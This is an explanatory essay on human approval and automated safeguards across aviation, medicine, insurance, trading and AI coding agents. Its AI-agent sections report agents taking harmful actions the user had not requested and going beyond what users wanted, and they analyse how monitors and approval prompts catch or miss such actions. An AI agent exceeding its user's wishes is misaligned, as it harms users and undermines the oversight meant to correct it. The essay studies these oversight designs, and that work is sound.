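The rule settled which instruction has priority, but pilots still have to follow that instruction. In *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection* (2022), Michalski and Drozdowski of Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, checked whether pilots do so. They used a year of radar data from the busiest part of European airspace, covering more than nine million flight hours, and compared each aircraft's vertical speed with the speed required 8, 12 and 16 seconds after the first instruction.

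| Time after the instruction | Instructions assessed | Followed | Response too weak | Opposite direction | Response excessive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 seconds | 1,032 | 38% | 24% | 34% | 5% |
| 12 seconds | 875 | 55% | 17% | 17% | 11% |
| 16 seconds | 706 | 58% | 11% | 11% | 20% |

The first row makes pilots look worse than they are. A pilot who reacts in five seconds and then accelerates at the rate assumed in the standard model needs slightly more than eight seconds to reach a full climb. An aircraft that was climbing fast when the instruction to level off arrived could still be climbing at that point, and appear to be going the wrong way. The share moving in the opposite direction halves by 12 seconds, which suggests that some of these pilots were responding late rather than disobeying. However, the later rows leave out instructions that ended sooner.

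But lateness doesn't fully explain the poor responses. Of the 42 instructions to climb that lasted at least 16 seconds, pilots had followed only six correctly by then. Poor responses also weren't confined to low altitudes, where pilots can more easily see the other aircraft and may trust their own judgment over the instruction.

The Eurocontrol researchers also tried a second method that allows for reaction time and the limits on acceleration. *Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA Using Radar Data* reports that this method finds far fewer pilots who ignored the instruction or went the wrong way, but that compliance is still low. The choice of measure also matters in experiments. *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories* (Pritchett and Fleming, 2013) found that crews complied for an average of 96.6 per cent of the time an instruction lasted, but complied fully in only 68 per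 cent of runs.

How much danger this causes is less certain. Michalski and Drozdowski found that aircraft passed with more vertical separation when pilots followed the instruction correctly. But according to FlightGlobal, Eurocontrol acknowledged that the cases were too few and too varied for statistically significant conclusions about safety. The study also did not investigate why pilots failed to comply, so its results do not distinguish pilots who were surprised from those who had the other aircraft in sight.

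### Systems that act without waiting

Manufacturers have responded by automating some of the pilot's work. Airbus offers a function that links TCAS to the autopilot. If the autopilot is on, it flies the avoidance manoeuvre while the crew monitors it and can take over. If it is off, the cockpit display guides the pilot through the manoeuvre.

A separate Airbus function reduces the number of instructions by slowing a climb or descent as the aircraft nears its assigned height. Nearly two-thirds of the instructions in the Eurocontrol data were to level off, typically because an aircraft was approaching its assigned height quickly while another was at the next level. Many of these aircraft would have levelled off anyway, so preventing the alert reduces safety less than removing a check on a real error would.

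Pritchett and Fleming's experiment suggests that automation doesn't always do better. An automatic response increased full compliance overall but greatly reduced it in crossing climbs, where one aircraft has to climb through the other's altitude. Training pilots also helped, while changes to the traffic display made no significant difference.

Fighter aircraft provide a clearer comparison, because the danger is often that the pilot cannot respond at all. Hard turns can drain blood from the brain until the pilot loses consciousness. An unconscious pilot cannot act on a warning that the ground is approaching or answer a request for permission to climb.

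Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* describes the alternative to waiting for a person, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which the US Air Force has used on F-16s since 2014. The system compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the wings level at the last moment and pulls up at five times the force of gravity. The pilot can override it.

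The computer takes over only when waiting longer would leave too little room to recover. This timing keeps most of the benefit of a human decision, because a pilot who is flying low on purpose, or who has already seen the hillside, can respond without interference. In one case, a student pilot with the Arizona Air National Guard passed out during a high-speed manoeuvre, and the system had begun to pull the aircraft up by the time he came round.

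The latest count comes from Tal Galaor, who heads Lockheed Martin's Israeli division. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) reported on 2 December that Galaor told a conference the system had saved at least 13 airmen and 12 F-16s, and that Israel's air force would install it. Other counts differ. The Mobility Forum's *Software Saves Lives* (2022) gives 11 aircraft but quotes an official who put the number of people at 15. Each figure also depends on a judgement that the pilot would otherwise have crashed, which is harder to prove for a distracted pilot than for an unconscious student. The trade magazine Aviation Week reports that the US Navy will also put the system on two of its own aircraft types.

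These results apply only partly to AI agents. The F-16 system guards against one well-defined danger with one manoeuvre, which its developers could test repeatedly. Air Combat Command, the Air Force's combat branch, reports 1,670 automatic recoveries in testing without a failure. Nobody can test a general-purpose agent this thoroughly, because it can take too many different actions.

The method of setting a deadline carries over better. Each of these cases has a default outcome if the person doesn't respond: the patient goes without the drug, the airliner stays on course, the fighter pulls up. Designers of an approval gate have to choose a default too, even if they don't think of it as a choice. An agent can wait all weekend for permission to delete old files. But an agent that detects a thief copying customer records probably shouldn't wait for permission to cut the connection, since staff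 can restore a connection within minutes but cannot get the records back.

### When the automatic action is wrong

Acting without a person is safer only if the action is usually right. Boeing's 737 MAX had software called MCAS that pushed the plane's nose down when a sensor indicated the nose was too high. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, and Boeing had left it out of the pilots' manuals. On 28 October 2018, a faulty sensor on a Lion Air flight made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly. The crew switched off the motor MCAS used and landed safely in Jakarta.

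The next day, a different crew took off in the same aircraft with the same fault. They tried to counter the software for several minutes without switching off the motor, and the crash killed all 189 people on board. In March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines crew facing a similar fault switched the motor off, but by then the aircraft was flying too fast for them to move the tail surface by hand. They turned the motor back on, the software pushed the nose down again, and 157 people died in the crash.

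If MCAS had needed the pilots' approval each time it acted, they could have refused a manoeuvre they were already fighting. The crashes are therefore evidence for human control, but they also show that an override is of little use to people who don't know what they are overriding or have too little time to use it. Boeing's redesign limited the software instead of adding an approval step. MCAS now compares two sensors and stays off if they disagree, acts only once each time the sensors indicate a problem, and cannot push the nose down harder than a pilot can pull it up.

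## Approving without reading

A reviewer can avoid the delays that a human step causes by approving every request immediately without reading it, but the step then catches no problems. Few people intend to work this way, but many come to do so through approval fatigue, the decline in attention that follows many similar requests.

### How people learn to approve

People respond less and less to a signal that keeps recurring without consequence, an effect psychologists call habituation. Permission prompts are likely to cause habituation because they look alike, appear in the same place and need the same click. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers who work with coding agents, cites earlier research in which people gave repeated warnings less attention over time.

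Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, connect approving without reading to dual-process theory, which distinguishes fast, automatic judgement from slow, deliberate reasoning. People mostly use fast judgement for routine decisions and don't easily switch to slow reasoning in the middle of a task. A dangerous request that follows forty harmless ones is therefore likely to get the same quick glance. They argue for better design but report no experiment of their own, and they say the evidence that users of coding agents mostly rely on fast judgement is early.

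When bad requests are rare, approving without reading can be sensible even for a user who isn't tired. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one request in 500 is bad and that reading a request properly takes 20 seconds. The user has to read for almost three hours, on average, to find one bad request. If the damage from a bad request typically takes an hour to repair, the user saves time by approving everything. The calculation changes if a request might wipe a customer database, but the user can't know that without reading it, and the customers may bear most of the loss.

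Experience does little to correct the habit. In this example, an unread approval turns out well 499 times in 500 and lets the agent continue at once, whereas a refusal interrupts the work. If an unread approval does cause harm, the harm may go unnoticed for weeks, until someone looks for a deleted file. By then, people may not connect it with a particular approval.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) reports, from interviews and a survey, that some software practitioners had given up reviewing the information in permission requests because of time pressure, fatigue or information overload. The researchers warn that repeated approval may reflect habit or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust. If a tool learns what the user wants from approvals given without reading, it will end up granting permissions that the user never considered.

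Reading the prompt doesn't always help. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 incident reports and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. Many of these users had switched the prompts off, but 31 reports involved uninformative prompts, which showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains to run.

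### Anthropic's experiment with a dangerous command

The most direct evidence on how well people review an agent's actions comes from Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers hired through a research vendor. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, not on their own projects. They knew someone was evaluating them, but not which behaviour was of interest. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one prompt with an obviously dangerous command, and the vendor logged the tester's answer. The command never ran, whatever the tester chose.

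The testers refused 13.6 per cent of the dangerous commands (143 in all). The rate was about 17 per cent early in a session but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic compared the testers with auto mode, in which an AI model checks the agent's actions and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. The check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89 per cent, and did equally well however long the session had lasted. Anthropic reports that it blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers refused only 6 that it allowed.

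| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If the testers had reviewed only the commands the check let through, the two together would have caught 943 commands, only six more than the check alone. This assumes that fewer prompts would not have made the testers more attentive, which may be too pessimistic.

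The 13.6 per cent figure may also understate how careful developers are in their own work. A tester in an artificial environment has little to lose from a bad command, while a developer could lose a week's work. Low stakes don't explain the decline during a session as easily, because the stakes were just as low at the start. But fatigue may not be the only cause. Anthropic doesn't report whether the dangerous prompt appeared at a random point. If testers who clicked quickly got through more prompts, they may have been overrepresented among those who saw the dangerous prompt late.

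A catch rate also means little without the rate of wrongful blocks, since a check that refused everything would catch every dangerous command. Anthropic does not give that rate for this experiment. Its *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version of the check wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 real actions by agents working for the company's employees. That version also missed 17 per cent of 52 actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. The sample is small, but agents had actually made these mistakes, and the check did somewhat worse on them than on the commands in the experiment.

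Anthropic has a commercial interest in these results because it sells Claude Code. It published the experiment to support making auto mode the default for new sessions on several plans from 14 August 2026. An agent that rarely stops for approval can do more work, and the company advertises that business customers who use auto mode complete about 25 per cent more pull requests. But it recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, and it conceded in the earlier article that switching to auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully checks every action.

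### What approval rates show

Anthropic reports that users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts in Claude Code, and suggests that many are clicking reflexively. The figure alone doesn't prove this, because a careful reviewer would also approve almost everything if few requests were bad.

When Claude Code presents a plan for approval before it starts work, users reject 39 per cent of them. Users are evidently willing to refuse things they care about and can understand. But people reject plans for many reasons, such as preferring another approach, and a plan is more likely to need changes than a command to list the files in a folder. The gap between 3 and 39 per cent therefore can't measure how much danger users overlook. The experiment is better evidence because the researchers knew which command was dangerous.

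The company also used an AI model to grade real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of the manually approved sessions, 6.3 per cent contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment, because people who choose auto mode may do different work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so they don't measure the risk of an ordinary session in either mode.

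People can pay less attention to approval prompts without paying less attention to the agent. *From Delegation to Action Approval* cites usage data showing that experienced Claude Code users turn on automatic approval more often than others but also interrupt the agent more often. Some of them may have moved their attention from individual requests to the work as a whole.

### Drug alerts

Prescribing software gives doctors a similar reason to click without reading. It warns them about allergies, doses and dangerous drug combinations, and they can usually override the warnings. In the 23 studies reviewed in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, clinicians overrode between 46 and 96 per cent of alerts. Expert assessors considered between 29 and 100 per cent of the overrides appropriate, so a high override rate may reflect either good judgement or neglect,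 depending on the hospital.

*Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* reports that prescribers at one large teaching hospital overrode 88.2 per cent of the 38,409 alerts for very severe drug interactions recorded between 2019 and 2021. When pharmacists reviewed overrides, they recommended a change in only 3.2 per cent of cases. Almost half the alerts concerned one combination of two types of blood thinner. The software caused false alarms because it checked for interactions over too long a period and did not account for patient details such as heart measurements.

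Even clinicians who override many alerts are often right to do so. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* studied primary care practices that had already screened their alerts to reduce unimportant warnings. The researchers examined eight overrides by each of the 62 clinicians with the highest override rates and judged 338 of the 496 (68 per cent) appropriate. The other 158 exposed patients to risks such as sharp falls in blood pressure and damage to the heart.

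Another hospital made careless overrides much harder. Doctors had to contact a pharmacist for a password that changed daily, and the pharmacist explained the danger before they could continue. *Physicians’ responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides* found that doctors still overrode 65.3 per cent of alerts. They had heard the warning, so inattention can't account for their overrides. The password rule resembles the nearly hard stop in the Philadelphia trial and carries a similar risk of delaying treatment.

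Doctors may also choose which alerts to read. In interviews at Geneva's university hospitals, they said they consulted alerts in rare, unfamiliar situations and ignored them for routine prescriptions. *How Regrouping Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry Layout Influences Physicians’ Prescription* (Wipfli, Ehrler and colleagues, 2016) then tested whether a different layout would help. In the trial, 22 doctors and medical students worked through fictional cases, with the alerts either beside the relevant prescription or together in a table. With the table, participants finished each case in an average of 117 seconds instead of 146 and spent less time looking at alerts. Their prescribing didn't change significantly, but a trial this small could easily have missed a modest effect.

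The comparison with AI agents has limits. A doctor who overrides an alert has already made a decision, often with knowledge of the patient that the software lacks. A user who approves an agent's command may never have thought about it before the prompt appeared. Ignoring a drug alert is therefore more likely to be an informed decision than approving an agent's action without reading it. In both cases, though, people have good reason to stop reading interruptions when most of them are false alarms.

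### Cigna's bulk denials

People may also approve without reading because their employer designed the job that way. In many American states, a health insurer's doctors must review a claim before the company can reject it on medical grounds. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna were signing such denials in batches without opening patients' files.

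Cigna's PxDx system compares the diagnosis on a claim with a list of diagnoses for which the company considers a test or treatment necessary. According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors used the system to deny more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to deny 50 claims.

Approval fatigue does not explain this well, because a doctor who never sees the file cannot check it, however alert they are. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive who helped create the system, told ProPublica that individual reviews would require many more doctors. Processing a denial in the usual way could cost a few hundred dollars, about as much as many of the tests in question. Paying cheaper claims had cost Cigna less than reviewing them. According to ProPublica, signing denials in bulk lowered the cost enough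 to make them worthwhile.

The doctors would also rarely have learned of a mistake. Cigna estimated in one document that only 5 per cent of people would appeal. Nick van Terheyden, himself a doctor, appealed after Cigna refused to cover his $350 vitamin D test as unnecessary, even though the test had found a deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial, but an outside reviewer overturned it seven months after the test.

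Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. In a fuller defence that July, Cigna (2023) described PxDx as a way to pay doctors faster for common, relatively cheap procedures. The company says that PxDx covers about 50 tests and procedures and that 94 per cent of the claims it checks are paid automatically. According to Cigna, the review takes place after treatment, so nobody is refused care, and most patients pay nothing extra if a claim is denied. Cigna also says the software only matches codes, without algorithms or AI, and that medical directors review the claims that don't match.

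The 94 per cent figure is evidence against the accusation that Cigna built PxDx mainly to deny claims, but it doesn't show how carefully doctors examined the other 6 per cent. Whether the software counts as AI also matters little here, because a doctor who signs a list without reading it adds no check, however simple the program that produced the list.

Patients sued Cigna in federal court in California in July 2023. In *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2025), Judge Dale Drozd found no real dispute that three of the six plaintiffs' claims had never gone through PxDx, so those three couldn't sue over its use. But he allowed part of the case to continue. Cigna had argued that its doctors satisfied the insurance plan's terms because they controlled PxDx. Hilton (2025) reported in *California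 Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* that Drozd rejected the idea that an algorithm could decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button".

That ruling interpreted the wording of an insurance plan, and at that stage the judge had to accept most of the plaintiffs' allegations as true. It therefore didn't settle what Cigna's doctors did. By August 2026, two named plaintiffs remained. In the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), the two sides proposed dates from October 2026 to March 2027 for filing their arguments over whether the case can proceed as a class action. An earlier order had set the trial for 30 November 2027. A similar class action over PxDx is under way in Connecticut.

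### Citigroup's 711 warnings

In a 2022 trading error at Citigroup in London, one click dismissed hundreds of warnings. On 2 May, a trader wanted to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the FCA, the UK's financial conduct regulator, the trader typed 58 million into the field for the number of units instead of the field for their value. This created an order to sell $444 billion of shares in 349 companies.

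The trader did check the size of the order, but the figure displayed was wrong. The software normally calculated it by multiplying the number of units by the price of the index. Because a data feed was down, the software used −1 as the price and displayed −58,000,000. The trader had expected to see 58 million and carried on.

A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, with only the first 18 visible without scrolling. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the PRA, the regulator responsible for the soundness of banks, 65 were hard blocks, which a trader couldn't override. The rest were soft blocks, and the trader overrode them all with a single button without reading the whole list.

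Scrolling to the end might not have revealed the mistake. The warning at the bottom of the list came from a soft block on baskets worth more than $100 million in total, but because of the missing data, it showed only that the total could not be found.

The hard blocks cancelled $248 billion of the order. A second pop-up then showed the remaining value, about $196 billion, which was more than 3,000 times what the trader had intended. The trader clicked "OK". This prompt was short and contained the number that mattered, so a long list can't fully explain the approval. A trader who is used to confirming orders may treat a final confirmation as a formality.

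Other automatic controls stopped or suspended most of the remaining orders, but Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader noticed the mistake and cancelled the rest, about 14 minutes after the first pop-up. Several European share indices fell sharply for a few minutes. Citigroup lost $48 million, and the two regulators fined it a total of £61.6 million.

There had been signs that traders were used to dismissing these pop-ups. After a smaller incident in November 2020, a trader on the same desk said that traders often received the pop-up because of problems with market data and price limits. Citigroup's internal auditors had reported three months earlier that nobody was monitoring whether overrides of the system's soft blocks were appropriate. The bank therefore had little chance of finding out that a warning was no longer effective.

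The FCA concluded that a hard block on the total value of a basket would have prevented the incident. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013, but the London desk had none. Eleven days after the error, the bank added a block for baskets above $4 billion. A fixed limit works well here because a basket worth $444 billion is almost certainly a mistake. It would not have stopped an order for $580 million instead of $58 million, so a person who reads the number is still useful in such cases.

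### How fewer requests can catch more

Suppose an agent sends a reviewer 50 requests a day, one of them dangerous. The reviewer reads each request carefully and has a 90 per cent chance of catching the dangerous one. To be safer, a manager then requires approval for another 450 actions a day, all harmless. The reviewer can still read only 50 requests carefully, and has only a 10 per cent chance of catching the dangerous one if it is among the rest.

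If the 500 requests arrive in random order, the dangerous one has a 10 per cent chance of being among those that get a careful reading. The overall chance of catching it is

0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, or 18 per cent.

The extra approvals have cut the catch rate from 90 to 18 per cent, although every dangerous action needed approval all along.

Now suppose that an automatic filter examines all 500 requests, forwards 50 to the reviewer and lets the others proceed. If the filter forwards the dangerous request on 80 per cent of days, the chance of catching it is 0.8 × 0.9, or 72 per cent, which is four times as high as when the reviewer had to approve everything.

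The filter's advantage depends on how badly the reviewer handles the other 450 requests. If the reviewer caught 70 per cent of dangerous requests among them instead of 10, reviewing everything would work just as well. The example's 90 per cent catch rate for careful reading is also optimistic. Anthropic's testers caught only about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session and 5 per cent later. At those rates, the filter would raise the overall catch rate from about 6 to about 14 per cent, which is still poor protection. With reviewers like these, blocking suspicious actions outright would be safer than forwarding them. Claude Code's auto mode works roughly this way. After a block, the agent usually looks for a safer alternative, and after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval.

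A filter can also remove information that people need. At Citigroup, a second team was monitoring trading for signs of disorder, but its software filtered out 226 of the 234 alerts about suspended orders. The team emailed a warning 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order. With AI agents, users may not be able to tell what a filter is leaving out. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites Michael and Roesner, who analyzed 21 proposals and five commercial agents and found that users often have to choose between repeated approvals and an automated review they can't inspect.

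A filter's miss rate is also hard to measure, because nobody reads the requests it lets through. In the example, the filter lets through 2,250 requests every five days, one of which is dangerous. A second reviewer who read 50 of these a day would come across a dangerous one about once every 45 days. Planting fake dangerous requests, as in Anthropic's experiment, produces results much sooner and tests both the filter and the reviewer, but only for the kinds of danger that somebody has thought to plant.

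## Requiring a person to judge before the machine

A reviewer who approves a request without reading it has formed no opinion of their own. A human-first rule requires the person to answer before seeing the machine's recommendation, so each case gets at least one opinion that the machine didn't influence. But a person must then fully judge every case, and people who have committed to an answer often ignore good advice that arrives afterwards.

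### How bad advice displaces good judgement

Requiring a person to judge first is a response to automation bias. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) shows how strong this bias can be. In an online experiment, 199 participants viewed photographs of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI offered suggestions with explanations, but it failed to identify the right ingredient on a quarter of the questions.

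On questions where the AI's suggestion was wrong, people working without the AI picked the right ingredient 49 per cent of the time, compared with 8 per cent for people who saw the suggestion straight away. Presumably, the bad advice led many of them away from an answer they could have found alone. Across all the questions, though, the AI raised the share of right ingredients from 42 to 56 per cent, so simply removing the advice would have made people worse at the task.

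Professionals are also vulnerable to automation bias. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes a study by Adnan Taib and colleagues in which radiologists read 60 mammograms with and without AI. When the AI had missed a cancer, the radiologists caught it 71 per cent of the time on their own but only 39 per cent with the AI. Eye tracking showed that they also searched these images less with the AI.

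The AI's false alarms did less harm. On the images the AI had wrongly flagged, radiologists correctly ruled out cancer more often with its help (39 per cent) than without it (21 per cent), perhaps because they could examine and dismiss a particular spot, which they can't do when the AI misses a cancer. The test set contained only 14 images of each kind of error, and the radiologists had little practice with the software, so the percentages don't predict error rates in a clinic.

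Warning people about AI's mistakes may not be enough. NEJM Clinician reports a trial in which 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT. Those whose ChatGPT suggestions contained deliberate errors reasoned significantly worse than those whose suggestions had none. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may still have reduced the damage.

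### What happens after the first answer

Under a human-first rule, a person judges alone, sees the machine's answer, and then decides whether to change their own. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested this rule by having 19 veterinary radiologists each examine 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's assessments from the start, and eight saw them only after recording their own.

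Radiologists who judged before seeing the AI's output spent about as long per image as those who saw it first, an average of about 190 seconds. Individual averages ranged from one minute to more than six, so a moderate difference could have gone unnoticed. The radiologists who saw the AI first also had to go through the findings themselves, so seeing it first could save them little time. A human-first rule adds much more time where the alternative is a quick check of the machine's work.

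The eight radiologists who judged first changed only 70 of 10,560 assessments. Most of the assessments were uncontroversial, since a dog usually has only a few of the 33 findings, but even when the radiologists' first answer conflicted with the AI's, they changed it only about 5 per cent of the time.

Fogliato and colleagues suggest that people resist reopening a task they have just finished. Earlier research also points to the effort already spent and the discomfort of admitting a mistake. But some of the radiologists' resistance was justified, because only 52 per cent of the findings that the AI flagged were present according to the reference diagnoses.

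The AI was more accurate overall (94 per cent) than the radiologists who saw its advice before making their own judgement (91 per cent) or after (90 per cent). Both groups rejected some of its correct advice. The study was too small to show whether the one-point difference between the groups was real.

Judging first also made the radiologists less likely to treat disagreement as a warning. When they found something the AI had not flagged, they said they would ask a colleague in 6 per cent of cases, compared with 11 per cent in the group that saw the AI first. For findings that need urgent care, the figures were 9 and 22 per cent. Those who judged first found the AI useful on 17 per cent of images, compared with 36 per cent in the other group.

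People can discount a machine's advice whether they see it before or after making their own judgment. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own information. If the same shadow on an X-ray misleads both the AI and the radiologist, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

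Buçinca and colleagues' experiment shows a similar trade-off. They compared showing the AI's suggestion immediately with three designs meant to make people think: deciding first, waiting 30 seconds for the suggestion, and having to request it. When the AI was wrong, these designs together raised the share of right ingredients from 8 to 27 per cent. But the overall share barely moved, from 56 to 57 per cent. A rough calculation from these averages suggests that the share fell from about 72 to 67 per cent when the AI was right.

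The three designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the results don't show that deciding first works better than the other two. The benefit also depended on the person. On the full task of choosing both what to remove and what to add, only people who enjoy demanding thought did significantly better with these designs when the AI was wrong.

### Newer experiments on the order

The largest recent trial with doctors found little advantage in making them go first. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues gave 70 American physicians up to six written cases and a version of GPT-4 set up to discuss diagnoses. Doctors who judged first scored 75 per cent before seeing the AI's analysis and 82 per cent after. Those who saw the analysis first scored 85 per cent.

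The three-point difference could easily be due to chance. The AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (95 per cent confidence interval 1.1 to 16) on the final diagnosis and the next steps, the parts that matter most for treatment. Seeing the AI second still helped more often than it hurt, raising scores on these parts in 52 of the 146 cases and lowering them in 12.

Doctors who judged first took an average of 688 seconds per case, compared with 631 for those who judged after the AI, but the difference was not statistically significant. The judge-first group's average rose to 723 seconds after the researchers excluded six of its doctors, who hadn't followed the instructions. That was about 15 per cent longer than the other group's average and statistically significant, but the researchers decided on this comparison only after the trial.

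The trial also showed that a chatbot's second opinion can partly repeat the doctor's first. Doctors who judged first pasted their answers into the chat along with the case. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list contained all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses in 48 per cent of the cases where the doctor went first, but in only 3 per cent of the others, even though the AI had instructions to disregard the doctor's answer. A doctor might mistake this repetition for confirmation. A product could avoid the problem by generating the AI's answer from the case alone, before giving it the doctor's answer.

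Judging before the machine doesn't always protect a correct answer either. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes an experiment by Filippo Pesapane and colleagues with six breast radiologists and 200 mammograms. The researchers secretly shifted 30 per cent of the AI's ratings by one category. When the AI's rating came first, radiologists followed the wrong rating in 36.1 per cent of these cases. When it came second, they changed a correct first reading to match the wrong rating in 33.9 per cent.

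The veterinary radiologists hardly ever changed their minds, while the Milan radiologists did so in a third of the manipulated cases. The form of the question may explain part of the difference, because moving a rating by one category is a smaller concession than declaring a finding present after calling it absent. The Milan radiologists may also have trusted their AI more.

Both error rates fell to about 17 or 18 per cent when radiologists used heatmaps showing which part of the image had influenced the AI. But every radiologist used the heatmaps in the last of three rounds, so practice may account for some of the improvement.

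People who revise a judgment after seeing a machine's output may be thinking carefully or deferring to the machine. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists read mammograms, saw the AI's output and could then revise their answers. Some changed a rating because the AI flagged something they had overlooked, and others because they trusted it more than their own judgment. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was trust in the AI. A log of revisions would not distinguish these motives unless it also recorded the reason for each change.

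The most favourable result for judging first comes from a test in which the AI made no mistakes. In *Thinking Twice*, Hussein Keke, Eisenhardt and Meske (2026) gave 130 people two well-known brain teasers. People without ChatGPT got 33 per cent right, and those who could consult it from the start got 49 per cent. A third group, who could try each puzzle alone before a second attempt with ChatGPT, got 67 per cent.

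The people who tried first also consulted ChatGPT about twice as often. Trying the puzzle themselves may have shown them that it was harder than it looked and made them more willing to take advice. The experiment therefore shows a way to make people less likely to neglect good advice. It can't show whether judging first helps people catch a machine's errors, because ChatGPT made none.

### Breast screening

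Breast screening has tried both orders in practice. Early computer aids, which marked suspicious areas on mammograms, were approved only for a second look after the radiologist's own reading. This was in effect a human-first rule, and the aids are now widely regarded as a failure. Most accounts blame the technology, but AuntMinnieEurope reports that Pesapane and colleagues suspect radiologists also relied too much on the marks or second-guessed correct first readings. A radiologist who abandons a correct all-clear because of a false mark recalls a healthy woman for more tests.

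In ordinary screening in Sweden, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI group of the Swedish MASAI trial, software scored every examination from 1 to 10 before any radiologist saw it. Examinations scored 1 to 9 went to one radiologist and those scored 10 went to two, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*. The radiologists could also see what the software had detected.

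*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the full results for about 106,000 women. Interval cancers are cancers diagnosed between screening rounds or within two years of a woman's last screening. The detection rates in the table's first row come from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert position paper.

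| | AI first | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The third row follows from the first two. In the AI group, screening caught 6.4 of the 7.95 cancers per 1,000 women that were eventually diagnosed, or 80.5 per cent. Most of the improvement came from finding more cancers at screening, while interval cancers fell by much less. Some cancers found at screening would never have caused illness, so finding more of them does not necessarily benefit patients. According to the position paper, a real benefit is more likely, since most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes.

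Interval cancers are a stricter test because they include tumours that screening missed. Their rate was 12 per cent lower in the AI group, but the confidence interval ran from 35 per cent lower to 18 per cent higher. The trial ruled out an increase of 20 per cent or more, which was its standard for success, but it did not establish that the AI reduced interval cancers.

In interim results, the AI group also needed 44 per cent less reading by radiologists. The design could save at most 50 per cent, by giving every examination to one radiologist instead of two. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that among the first 80,033 participants, radiologists recalled 2.2 per cent of women in the AI group and 2.0 per cent in the other group. The false-positive rate was 1.5 per cent in both.

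MASAI is strong evidence that screening can work well when the AI analyzes images first, but it didn't test the effect of the order separately. The AI and control groups differed in whether AI was used, how many radiologists read each image, and what the radiologists saw while reading. A trial of the order would need a group whose radiologists recorded a reading before seeing the AI's marks. Such a group could keep much of the reduction in reading work, because the software could still select in advance which examinations needed a second radiologist.

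Another way to keep the judgements independent is to hide each from the other. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes the ScreenTrustCAD study, in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score passed a threshold, the case went to a group discussion even when neither radiologist had flagged it. This worked better than conventional reading. No radiologist had to overrule their own answer alone, but two radiologists still read every image, so the design lacked MASAI's main saving.

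### When judging first is worth the time

How often the machine is right makes a large difference. Fogliato and colleagues reported the radiologists' accuracy separately for cases where the AI was right and where it was wrong, using the findings on which they expected experts to disagree least:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist saw the AI first | 96% | 62% |
| Radiologist judged first | 94% | 66% |

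If the AI is right on a share a of findings, overall accuracy is 0.96a + 0.62(1 − a) when people see the AI's output first and 0.94a + 0.66(1 − a) when they judge first. Judging first therefore improves accuracy only when the AI is right on less than two-thirds of findings. If the AI were right 94 per cent of the time, judging first would lower accuracy by about 1.6 percentage points.

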